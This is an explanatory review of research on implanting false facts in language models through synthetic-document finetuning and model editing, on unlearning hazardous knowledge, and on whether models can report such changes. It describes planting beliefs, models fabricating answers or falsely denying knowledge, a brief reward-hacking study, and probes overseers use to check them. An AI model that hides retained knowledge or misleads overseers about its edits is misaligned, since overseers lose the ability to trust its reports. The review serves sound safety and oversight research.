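Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They graded the claims by how hard each one should be for the model to accept.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
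| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

The events after the cutoff are the least informative, because the unedited model often found them plausible. At least one event on the published list, the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers, really happened.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) arguing for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each multi-paragraph description into single-sentence claims and edited those. These claims suit AlphaEdit badly because it links one subject to one object. "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" means little without Kansas and 2022, but adding them blurs the key the edit relies on. AlphaEdit's poor results below may therefore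 apply more to complicated stories than to facts like Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue.

### Does the model use the claim unasked?

Three of the tests contain no direct question about the claim. In one, the model does a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. In another, it answers a question about a consequence of the claim, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. In the third, the model roughly estimates a number that depends on the claim, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

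Models given the claim by SDF or by a prompt used it in all three, though much less reliably when the claim was egregious. AlphaEdit models mostly didn't use it. One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices set by Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the SDF model recommended them and cited Dr Elena Marconi's 2018 research, which exists only in the implanted story. The AlphaEdit model weighed both sides and never mentioned Fibonacci.

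Much of the model's success on indirect questions depended on the variety of the training documents. When Slocum and colleagues used the same number of documents but made them all paraphrases of one description, the model did much worse on these questions. It did about as well on direct questions, so those alone would not have revealed the drop.

Even a large SDF run may not change a model's behaviour in the way its developers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 200 million tokens of synthetic documents, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used per claim, to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to keep the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it learned to reward hack, but it did not. However, this belief is partly about values, and Slocum and colleagues tested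 only factual beliefs.

### What does the model "actually" believe?

In the test closest to a self-report, the question follows a warning that the model was just finetuned on something false. The warning asks the model to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", using common sense and first principles.

The warning was true of the SDF models, but it only slightly reduced how often they gave the implanted answer. When asked about the Kansas vote, the SDF model replied that, according to verified information, the amendment had passed. In fact, about 59% of voters rejected it. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both abandoned the claim and gave the true result. The AlphaEdit model also said it was not bound by any finetuning, although the researchers had just edited its weights.

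The prompted model could evaluate the false claim like any other text in its prompt, and its weights still held the real result, so its better answer isn't evidence of self-knowledge. An SDF model doesn't have the claim in its prompt to evaluate.

The SDF result has two possible explanations, and both could be true. One is that the model has no access to the change. It may still hold the true result somewhere, but nothing marks the implanted one as recent or suspect, so the model can't use the warning to identify it. The other is that the model now believes the implanted claim and so has nothing else to report. In that case, "The amendment passed" is an honest answer, but the model is wrong about Kansas.

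The warning's wording makes the readings harder to separate. Common sense can help a model doubt a false law of physics, but nobody can work out the result of a 2022 referendum by reasoning alone. A model could therefore pass the test on egregious claims, where SDF did worst, by noticing that they are implausible, without knowing anything about its own training.

Another experiment supports the idea that models keep no usable record of where a claim came from. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as without the notice. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF didn't weaken the implanted beliefs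 either.

The researchers also asked models to name the false information they had recently learned. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes could. But they named the same topic about as often when the researchers said the new information was true, so they were probably naming whichever topic was easiest to recall. Adding the web pages and excluded marker from the standard SDF recipe almost removed the ability. Asking whether the model had any "surprising" beliefs worked better, apparently because words like "unexpected" were far more common in the synthetic documents than in web text.

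### Believing a false law of gravity, except when criticising it

The model that was taught an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a text stating the same law, it correctly identified the law as false.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model has nothing else to report. It evidently kept enough of the real physics to recognise the error, but used it only when asked to look for errors. An overseer would conclude that the model believed the false law after asking only physics questions, and that it did not after asking only for criticism. When the claim was more plausible, the model usually kept asserting it under the same test. For example, when asked to find the mistake in a text about the Kansas vote, the SDF model quibbled over the details of an abortion ban and repeated that the amendment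 had passed.

Plausibility also explains much of the variation between claims. The probability the unedited model gave to the false version of a claim predicted how well SDF implanted it, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures.

SDF models also often defended the implanted claim in a four-turn debate, using details from the implanted story when Claude pointed out contradictions and argued against it. A prompted model in the same debate eventually conceded that its account was problematic. Documents were more effective than arguments, and SDF models often gave up the claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search result supporting the false version moved unedited models by a similar amount, so this mostly shows how readily models defer to what they read.

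A model might also defend a claim because it is playing someone who believes it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a LessWrong post, argues that current tests can't distinguish such role-play from belief. Slocum and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. The model passed the ordinary belief questions, which supports the post's objection. But its answers changed when the researchers told it to scrutinise its beliefs, and when a false answer would have caused real harm. When harm was at stake, SDF models held on to subtle claims and claims about pre-cutoff events much more firmly than the pretending model did.

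This rules out the kind of role-play that a prompt produces, but role-play trained into the weights might be more persistent. The LessWrong post regards harmful claims as only a slight improvement. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model learns from text by many authors and may simulate different speakers in different contexts, so it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. The gravity model could be simulating one speaker when it solves problems and another when it corrects mistakes.

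### Does more reasoning bring the truth back?

If the old knowledge is still there, a model might find it by thinking for longer. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, with six of the claims: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps
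- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- asking the model to think for anything from five seconds to a simulated working day
- cutting the reasoning off, or forcing it to continue, at a fixed number of tokens

In every condition, the model was instructed to examine how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes, then settled on 450°F. The model changed its mind partway through at most 10% of the time, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

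The model's longest useful reasoning was about 1,200 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model. Beyond that, it repeated itself. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question what they already believe, but that future training might give them more.

### What probes find, and what the model can say

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained one to tell true statements from false ones, using questions about how to categorise real things. When they applied it to the implanted claims after SDF, the probe mostly classed the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false, except for the most egregious claims.

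The same happened with prompting, although prompted models dropped the claims under pressure. This kind of probe therefore seems to detect what a model is treating as true at the moment, which may not be a lasting belief. When the researchers instructed the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probe's reading fell more for prompted models than for SDF models, matching the pattern in the models' answers.

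A stricter test looks for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 ordinary facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics, with labels marking which claims were false, and tested it on the remaining one. They implanted true claims in the same way as false ones to keep the probes from detecting only synthetic training.

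These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. For SDF, they missed all five events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. The ordinary probe still classified as true many of the SDF claims that these probes caught, so a claim can resemble the truth in one respect and differ from it in another.

The difference doesn't necessarily show disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues broke the stricter probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how "normal" something was. The last may arise because the synthetic documents often describe their claims as surprising.

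A probe can detect a difference that the model may not be able to report, as with the classifiers that Ashuach and colleagues trained. The probe learned from labelled examples, which the model doesn't have. The model could report the difference only if its later layers also used it to answer questions about the model's own beliefs, and ordinary training does little to encourage this. The same applies to classifiers that detect edits.

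The stricter probes used the 8-billion-weight model and the warning test used the 70-billion-weight one, so the experiments don't quite show a single model failing to report a difference that probes can detect in it. A good test would run both on the same model and score hedged replies separately. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers, which would have included "I'm not sure which version to trust", arguably the best response to the warning.

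### One edited fact leaves many possible worlds

Explaining a belief usually means citing other facts that support it. An edit that changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English supplies no such facts. Perhaps she grew up in London, or perhaps English parents raised her in France, but the edit request doesn't specify either.

Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. They ask, for example, where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. Philosophers who study belief revision, or how to change beliefs rationally given new information, have no agreed way to choose between such possibilities. People at least usually know who told them something and on what evidence, whereas most editing methods receive only a prompt and an answer. SDF avoids part of the problem because its documents supply the missing supporting facts.

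To have a right answer to compare against, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from Wikidata in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world. They then computed what an ideal reasoner should believe after each edit:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

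The sum covers all the schools the person might have attended. Suppose 70% of people from school A become politicians, but only 10% of those from school B. Someone who is 95% sure that Grace went to B should give her a 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 13% chance of being a politician. After an edit that makes A 95% likely instead, the chance should rise to 67%.

The edited model learned a person's new school but didn't revise that person's occupation to match. The edits, made by training a small adapter, succeeded on every edited prompt. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same person, the model answered correctly only 1% of the time. Its answers about other people hardly changed, so general damage doesn't explain the failure. In one case, the model didn't even accept the statement that the new fact "is true".

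Larger models may do better. Hase and colleagues note that theirs memorised the sentences without acquiring basic logical skills. But pretrained models also connect edited facts poorly with related facts. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested edits with questions that require two reasoning steps. Llama 3.1 8B answered 14.0% of them correctly after editing with AlphaEdit, compared with 1.5% before.

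Related facts that the edit leaves unchanged can also lead back to the old fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) gives the example of an edit that moves Harry Potter from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school of magic. If the model still says that Ron Weasley was Harry's schoolmate, that Ron is in Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is part of Hogwarts, those facts imply that Harry attended Hogwarts. A model that tries to justify "Ilvermorny" will encounter the same facts.

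### Models that assert the new fact and then deny it

Edited models can contradict the new fact when they write more than a short answer. Li and colleagues counted how often a model stated the new fact, then explicitly contradicted it and never returned to it. They call this self-refutation. For instance, after an edit that moved the origin of cricket from England to Australia, a model wrote that Australia had created the game, then said this was wrong because England had created it.

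The table shows self-refutation rates for the edits behind the two-step questions. Counterfactual edits insert false claims, and updates insert plausible real-world changes, such as a new head of government. AdaLoRA trains a small adapter on the new fact.

| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B, counterfactual | Qwen2.5 7B, counterfactual | Llama 3.1 8B, update | Qwen2.5 7B, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 29.4% | 30.8% | 5.4% | 30.1% |
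| MEMIT | 24.2% | 29.4% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 47.3% | 29.2% | 16.4% | 20.1% |

Li and colleagues asked about each edit in several ways and counted the edit if any response contradicted itself, so the rate for single answers would be lower. Some of their prompts also listed both the old and the new answer and told the model to describe the subject, which encourages it to mention the old fact. On the other hand, they left out edits that the model never asserted. The updates are an easier test because the models already knew many of them.

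Li and colleagues argue that the fault lies in overwriting isolated facts, however well the editor does it. To show this, they made an unedited Qwen model begin its reply with the new answer and let it continue, and it refuted itself in 95.6% of cases. They treat this as a perfect edit with no side effects, but the comparison seems weak because an unedited model should correct a false opening sentence. The result is more useful as a baseline. Qwen models edited with AlphaEdit or MEMIT refuted themselves far less often, so those edits must change more than the opening words.

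Self-refutation has some benefits for an overseer. It exposes knowledge that survived the edit but that a short answer would hide, and when the edit is false, the model ends up giving the true answer. But the model presents the edited fact as a mistake in its answer and doesn't report a change to its knowledge.

Other studies describe similar behaviour in models that reason before answering. Besides the example of Japan and Swedish, *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* gives a case in which a model labelled an edited claim about a marriage "fictional" before dropping it. *CRANE* (2026) reports that models which reason about images often describe the picture, acknowledge that it contradicts the new fact and then reject the new fact. In its clearest cases, however, the new fact was in the prompt rather than the weights. *Propagation and Pitfalls*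 (2024) found that success on the edited fact poorly predicted whether the facts a model recalled while reasoning agreed with the edit.

### Where do the reasons come from?

Li and colleagues' own method, CODE, gives the model a reason along with the fact. Another language model writes a news story that explains the change. In the story for an edit that credits ABBA with U2's album *The Unforgettable Fire*, an archivist finds the original tapes in Sweden. A copy of the unedited model reads the story and answers questions about the fact. CODE then trains the model to give similar answers without the story.

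Li and colleagues found that adding the stories to the training reduced self-refutation on the counterfactual edits in the table from 22.7% to 6.5% for Llama and from 54.4% to 5.8% for Qwen. Accuracy on two-step questions also rose, to 67.0% for Llama and 75.3% for Qwen.

The researchers then added "Why?" to their questions. The models trained with CODE gave reasons that matched the invented story for 66.0% to 86.5% of successful counterfactual edits, depending on the model and the type of question, and for 91.3% to 98.8% of successful updates. When asked about the album, a model answered that newly found archival material showed that ABBA had made the original recordings.

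These explanations track the edit because training supplied both the fact and the reason. They are false, but nothing in the reply distinguishes them from a true account of how historians corrected a mistake. The SDF model that cited Dr Marconi also gave an explanation supplied in training. A fluent explanation with names and dates may therefore show only that whoever changed the model also supplied those details.

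Li and colleagues report the "Why?" test only for CODE, so their results don't show what reasons a model gives after a MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit. Those edits supply no reasons, so any reasons the Darrieux model gave for "English" would be invented, like the London birthplace that followed the MEMIT edit. The most accurate reply would be that the model associates her with English but can't say why.

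An overseer can still learn something by checking the model's reasons. The edit changes one answer, but the details supporting it have to agree with each other and with outside sources. The overseer could ask for the reasons in several fresh conversations to see whether the model repeats the same story, as it should if training supplied one, or makes up a new one each time. A consistent story could still be false, so the overseer would also have to look for the archivist's tapes or Dr Marconi's paper.

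## After unlearning, does a model say that it does not know?

Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, instead of replacing it, and then asks the model whether it knows what her mother tongue was. The model can say that it does not know the answer when it still does, which misleads a developer checking the removal. It can also invent an answer after losing the knowledge, which misleads a user asking about Darrieux.

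The reply alone doesn't show which of these has happened, so a test needs to measure both what the model says about its knowledge and how well it does when it has to answer. Counting "I don't know" separately from "I can't help with that" also helps, because the second reply isn't a claim about knowledge. Most studies count the two together.

### Nine methods on hazardous biology

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) took both measurements for nine unlearning methods. (This is a different group from Gu, Huang and colleagues and from Gu, Zhang and colleagues.) They used questions from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Most results are for Zephyr-7B, and some are for a second model with 8 billion weights, which the paper calls Llama 3 in some places and Qwen 3 in another.

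They measured remaining knowledge by accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. They then asked each model about 1,200 open-ended questions and computed the rejection rate, the share of questions on which the model refuses or says it is uncertain. After each refusal they asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and told the model to answer yes or no. A "yes" or a fresh refusal counted as standing by the first reply. The two-round rate is the share of all questions on which the model refuses and then stands by that refusal.

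| Zephyr-7B | Rejection rate | Two-round rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% |

RMU, ME+GD and BLUR all scramble the model's internal features on the forget set. Gu, Du and colleagues judged RMU the best of the nine methods at removing knowledge while keeping general ability, yet the RMU model admitted ignorance no more often than the original model. When they asked it about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, it made up a description. In a check, the program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 2.3% of ordinary answers as refusals, so the first two rejection rates could be mostly false alarms.

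Refusal training after RMU raised the rejection rate to 63.41%, but the model kept only 41% of those refusals after the follow-up. Refusal training alone did worse. On the second model, it lowered accuracy only from 71.1% to 70.7%, so the model still had the knowledge. The rejection rate rose from 5.9% to 15.0%, but the trained model dropped about two-thirds of its refusals after the follow-up, while the original model kept almost all of its own. After two rounds, both the trained and original models said they did not know the answer to between 5% and 6% of questions.

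Part of the collapse could come from the wording of the follow-up question. The refusal training used replies such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which decline to answer without saying that the model doesn't know. If someone then asks the model whether it is sure it doesn't know, "no" may be the accurate reply.

The other weakness is that a model can pass by saying "yes" to everything. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with WHP+, a method that obscures facts about a person with invented ones, answered "yes" to every yes/no question they asked about the people it was supposed to forget. Also asking "Do you in fact know the answer?" would catch this, because a "yes" to that question would retract the refusal.

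### Picking "I don't know" from a list

Gu, Du and colleagues also added a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions and counted how often each model chose it. They then replaced that option with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that chooses the fifth option because it lacks the answer should choose "I don't know" often and the weather sentence rarely.

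Methods based on gradient ascent failed this test badly. After unlearning with NPO (negative preference optimisation, a restrained form of gradient ascent), the second model chose "I don't know" on 71.0% of questions and the weather in California on 71.1%. With a variant called NPO+SAM, it chose each on 57.14%, or four-sevenths. The researchers used seven prompt formats, and the reported spread across them is exactly what would result if the model picked the slot on every question in four formats and on none in the other three. If so, the prompt format alone determined whether the model picked the slot.

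These models had lost much more than their knowledge of biology. NPO cut Zephyr's correct answers on a set of general-knowledge questions from 1,591 to 53, and the model stopped following instructions altogether.

When the researchers moved the extra option to a random position among the five, where chance is 20%, the high rates disappeared.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
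|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87% | 3.69% |
| Refusal training | 22.36% | 19.61% |
| RMU | 18.32% | 15.51% |
| NPO | 19.24% | 17.65% |

The original model preferred "I don't know" to nonsense by about six points (the gap between the columns), and each unlearned model preferred it by less than three. Unlearning seems to have made the models worse at choosing "I don't know" for its meaning, even though they now had more reason to choose it.

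### Steering a model into a refusal state

The remedy that Gu, Du and colleagues propose is ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), which they apply to a model after RMU. They first wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and told the model to admit uncertainty. They recorded its internal state just before each reply and averaged the 20 states into one refusal vector, r. Then they trained the model on text from the forget set to minimise

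Loss = (1/n) Σ ‖h_t − c·r‖²

Here h_t is the activation at a chosen layer for token t, n is the number of tokens in the text, and c is a constant that sets the length of the target. The only change to RMU's loss is that r replaces the random vector, so text about the topic leads to the state that came before "I don't know".

ReVa's rejection rate on Zephyr was 60.86%, about the same as with refusal training, but it fell less over two rounds, to 45.42%. When ReVa was applied after BLUR, the two rates were 64.31% and 63.00%. Accuracy on the four-option questions was 30.6%, close to guessing, and general exam scores hardly changed. In a test with five rounds of natural follow-ups, the rejection rate fell from 63.98% to 25.49%.

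On multiple-choice questions, the ReVa model mostly guessed instead of saying that it did not know. It chose "I don't know" on 7.18% of questions according to one table in the paper and 3.18% according to another. Both figures are far below its rejection rate on open questions, although the model had the same knowledge in both formats.

This suggests that ReVa may have taught the model to refuse without making it aware that it lacks the knowledge. The loss pushes every token of the forget text towards refusal, whether or not the model still knows the fact, so recognizing that a question is about dangerous biology would be enough to trigger a refusal. However, when the researchers skipped RMU and applied ReVa to a model that still had the knowledge, it refused on under 3% of questions, so the refusals seem to depend on the forgetting. But the training lasted at most 150 steps and may have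 been too weak to change a model whose features were intact.

One could test whether ReVa teaches a model to notice gaps in its knowledge by using RMU to remove two unrelated topics, then applying ReVa with text from only one of them. A model that had learned to notice gaps should admit ignorance about both topics, while a model that had learned a response to certain text should admit ignorance about the topic used in ReVa and invent answers about the other. One could also reteach some of the removed facts and check whether the model stops saying it doesn't know those facts but still says so about the rest.

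### Admissions that nobody trained

Sun and colleagues' result looks more like a real admission of ignorance, because their method, DF-MCQ, contains no examples of refusal. It generates a few hundred multiple-choice questions about a person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. It also uses similar questions about other people to keep the model from doing this on every question.

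After this training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.72% of open questions about the forgotten people, compared with 9.23% after WHP+ and none before unlearning. When asked where Benedetto Varchi was born, the WHP+ model answered New York City, while the DF-MCQ model replied that it couldn't find any information on him. Sun and colleagues argue that an assistant that has already learned to decline unfamiliar questions will decline these by itself once the knowledge is gone.

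That would be the best case for an overseer, because the model's report would result from its loss of knowledge. But the researchers had each model write about the target person after every pass through the data, and adjusted the learning rate until it replied that it had no information. They therefore selected for this reply, although they didn't train the models to give it.

The model may still have had some of the knowledge. When forced to answer yes or no, it said yes to 77.6% of true statements about the forgotten people and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. A model that knew nothing about these people would say yes to both at the same rate. But there were only 23 true statements, and names give hints about nationality, so the difference may not come from memory. On five-option questions, the model scored 18.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

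### Is the knowledge masked or absent?

An outside check on a model's "I don't know" has to distinguish a model that hides a fact from one that lacks it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the available checks on models already known to hold or lack the facts in question. The facts were the birth cities of 156 invented people, each drawn from a list of 12 cities. One version of the model learned all the facts that were to be unlearned later. A second never saw them. A third learned them and then went through unlearning with its lower layers frozen, so those layers still held the facts whatever the model said.

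Answers to the original and reworded questions barely separated the third from the second, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Three internal checks scored higher, from 0.65 to 1.00: probes, reading predictions off the middle layers, and measuring how fast the model relearned related facts.

These checks can disagree. Probes found no more in the models unlearned with NPO, or in one of the two unlearned with RMU, than in a model that had never learned the facts. But the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster than that model did. So a probe that finds nothing doesn't establish that a model's "I don't know" is accurate.

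Kaleem found another sign that needs only output probabilities. Every unlearned model gave a person's correct birth city a lower probability than a model that had never been taught it did. Even in the mildest case, RMU, the probability was more than 2,000 times lower. Some of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of correct answers about people none of the models had been trained on, but the drop was always larger for the forgotten people. "I don't know" doesn't describe such a model well, because it can no longer give the answer but keeps something that singles it out.

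These were small models (124 and 596 million weights) with synthetic facts, and none of them had to report on its own knowledge. Unlearning also does not always make facts less probable than they are in a model that never learned them. Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, for that effect, but their headline figure is a difference in loss, and the lower loss means that the forgotten facts were more probable than in a model that never learned them. Those models matched the reference on the wordings used in training but still held the facts under other wordings. Yang and Yeung did find that gradient ascent and NPO make facts too improbable.

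*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) also found a wording effect. On one science dataset, unlearned models got 25% of the questions they had missed in the original form right in every reordered version of the options, compared with 6% for a model retrained without the data. There was no such difference on a second dataset.

Few developers can afford to train a copy of a large model that was never taught the subject. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose a check that doesn't need one. They give the model a question that names the subject and the same question with the name anonymised, then subtract the second internal state from the first. For a subject the model knows, the differences from many questions point in similar directions, and for an unknown subject they scatter. The measure separated Harry Potter from invented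 authors in all ten models they tried. But Harry Potter is also far more famous than any invented author, and a developer needs to distinguish a forgotten subject from one that was never in the training data. After unlearning, the measure correlated with how easily attackers recovered the knowledge, but the direction of the correlation depended on the attack.

### Separating forgetting from refusing

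In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) treat the two errors as separate training problems. They use models that take images as well as text, and invented people who each have a photograph and a biography. Their goal is "honest ignorance", where what the model says matches what it still knows.

Their method, FASD, has one objective that lowers the probability of the words to be forgotten. Another trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that is instructed to say it has no information about the person. The researchers block the forgotten words in the copy's output, because the copy can still produce them and could train the model to do so again. A third objective protects the model's other answers.

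The table compares FASD on Qwen3-VL-8B with two controls that do not change the weights: an instruction to say "I don't know" and a steering vector that pushes the model towards refusal. "Forced" means the model had to choose one of four options.

| Model | Said exactly "I don't know" | Right when forced |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 64.2% |
| Instruction only | 100% | 43.3% |
| Steering only | 92.5% | 45.8% |
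| FASD | 70.0% | 15.8% |

The two controls show that a refusal is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. No knowledge had been removed from their weights, and the models with the highest refusal rates still picked the right answer far more often than chance. FASD refused less often, yet it retained less knowledge. Its score of 15.8% is below chance, which could itself reveal the right answer, but it scored 27.7%, close to the 25% expected by chance, when the options were rotated through all four positions.

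The controls' accuracy on the forced test fell by about 20 points although they had forgotten nothing, so pressure to refuse can lower accuracy even when a model is forced to answer. This may explain some of FASD's drop.

The refusal and forgetting objectives are not as separate as the title suggests. Forced accuracy was 58.3% without the refusal objective, barely below the starting point, and 50.0% without the forgetting objective. It fell to 15.8% only when the two were combined, so removing the knowledge depends on both. When Chen and colleagues used paraphrased questions and altered photographs of the same people, ordinary multiple-choice accuracy was 40%, compared with 5% on the original forget set. An "I don't know" from this model is therefore better supported than one from the controls, but mainly for the questions it was trained on.

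Refusals can also spread to questions the model should still answer. When the researchers dropped the objective that protects other answers, the model refused every question about people it was supposed to remember. *ASRU* (2026) describes a milder problem, in which a steered model could refuse but had trouble telling forgotten items from retained ones. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve this distinction, as does *RULE* (2025), which defines forgetting as a policy of refusing. Both methods reward the model for refusing during training, so its refusals are weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer.

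### Confidence after unlearning

Nobody appears to have compared a language model's stated confidence about forgotten facts before and after unlearning. The closest evidence is about output probabilities, and the results vary with the unlearning method.

After unlearning with DF-MCQ, the model spread its probability almost evenly over five options and was right about a fifth of the time, so its confidence matched its accuracy. However, DF-MCQ trains the model to produce that even spread. Gu, Du and colleagues found that models unlearned by gradient ascent became more certain as they became less accurate, putting nearly all their probability on a few tokens, often irrelevant ones. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found that an image classifier was less confident on pictures from the forgotten class than on correctly classified pictures from other classes, which is at least the right direction.

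*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that after RMU, the spread of a model's probabilities was a poor guide to when it should abstain, because the model was often confident about the facts that had survived. A score based on internal states before and after unlearning worked better. Raw probabilities can also mislead researchers who use them to decide what a model knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.144 for Qwen3.5-27B, which rescaling cut to 0.062.

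There is only indirect evidence about how confident models say they are after unlearning. Unedited models tend to rate their own answers highly whether or not the answers are true, so an RMU model that invents a description of Vioxx would probably rate it highly too.

### Is "honesty" the right word?

Gu, Du and colleagues call an unlearned model dishonest if it fabricates an answer, drops a refusal under mild questioning, or confidently reproduces the knowledge it was meant to forget. The last criterion is odd, because a model that still knows a fact and states it when asked has failed to forget, but its answer is true and reflects what it knows. Here the honest reply is not the one the developer wants, and the definition classes it as dishonest.

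Fabrication is closer to an error than to a lie. Lying normally means saying what one believes to be false in order to deceive, and the RMU model has no better account of Vioxx to conceal. Even a model that never learned the material may not say that it does not know. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which the gold-standard reference model repeats itself when asked about an invented author.

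Masked knowledge fits the word better, since the model denies having knowledge that it demonstrably has. But developers trained it to give that denial, and these experiments don't show that the model represents the denial as false. It could just have learned to give that reply whenever the topic comes up.

There is a case for keeping the term "honesty". Researchers who study language models already use it to mean knowing one's limits and expressing them consistently, and acting on an invented answer is just as bad for a user when nobody meant to deceive them. But the measures don't always capture even that sense. One of the honesty scores for retained knowledge is the share of a model's own answers that it later calls reasonable, so a model that approved of everything it wrote would get a perfect score.

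The terms "false denial" and "fabrication" describe the two errors without implying a motive. None of these studies looked for a motive. That would take a different experiment, such as one that checks whether a model withholds a fact only from people who seem likely to act on it.

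## Can a model tell that it has been changed?

To report an edit without guessing, a model would have to detect a trace that the edit leaves in its activations. Researchers have trained classifiers that find such traces, but it is much less clear that the model itself can use them.

### Classifiers that recognise edited facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* trained classifiers to tell edited facts from unedited ones. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits in each of 16 settings, which combined two models, two datasets and four editors: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, a relative of MEND that can make many edits at once. They kept only edits that also worked on a paraphrase, and used the paraphrase to query the model. The classifier's inputs were the model's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt and its 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The training set contained only 63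 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing gives about 50.

| Editor | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
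| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |

The researchers attribute ROME's high scores to the very high probabilities that it gives to edited answers. Most of the unedited facts in the comparison had low probabilities, so the classifier may partly be detecting unusual certainty, and might wrongly flag an unedited fact that the model knows very well. Testing the classifier on facts that the unedited model already gives with near-certainty would show whether it does.

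The classifiers transferred well to related models. A classifier trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL scored 95 on ROME edits to a version finetuned to follow instructions, almost the same as on the original. When the researchers also switched datasets, scores stayed between 83 and 91 for ROME and between 70 and 77 for MEMIT. But for MALMEN edits from CounterFact, scores fell to 25.9 on GPT-J and 6.8 on GPT-2 XL.

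The user of such a classifier has to know which editing method to train it on and which fact to ask about. The researchers leave for future work the broader question of whether a model has been edited at all.

### Why the model may have nothing to report

A ROME edit changes the edited matrix's output for a token only in proportion to how much the token's key overlaps with Darrieux's key. This is a reason to doubt that the edited model could tell whether it has been changed.

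Suppose the overseer asks, "Has anyone changed any of your knowledge?" The question doesn't mention Darrieux, so the overlap should be close to zero at every token. The later layers then receive almost the same input as before the edit, and the model answers almost exactly as the original model would. If the overlap were exactly zero at every token, the edited and unedited models would give every reply with the same probability, so no reply could track the edit.

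Naming Darrieux in the question avoids this problem, because her name retrieves the new value. But the optimiser set that value to make "English" likely, and nothing in the editing objective rewards a "yes" to a question about alteration. A "yes" would depend on the later layers happening to respond to the trace because of something they learned before the edit. A high probability for "English" is not enough to identify an edit, since well-established facts have high probabilities too.

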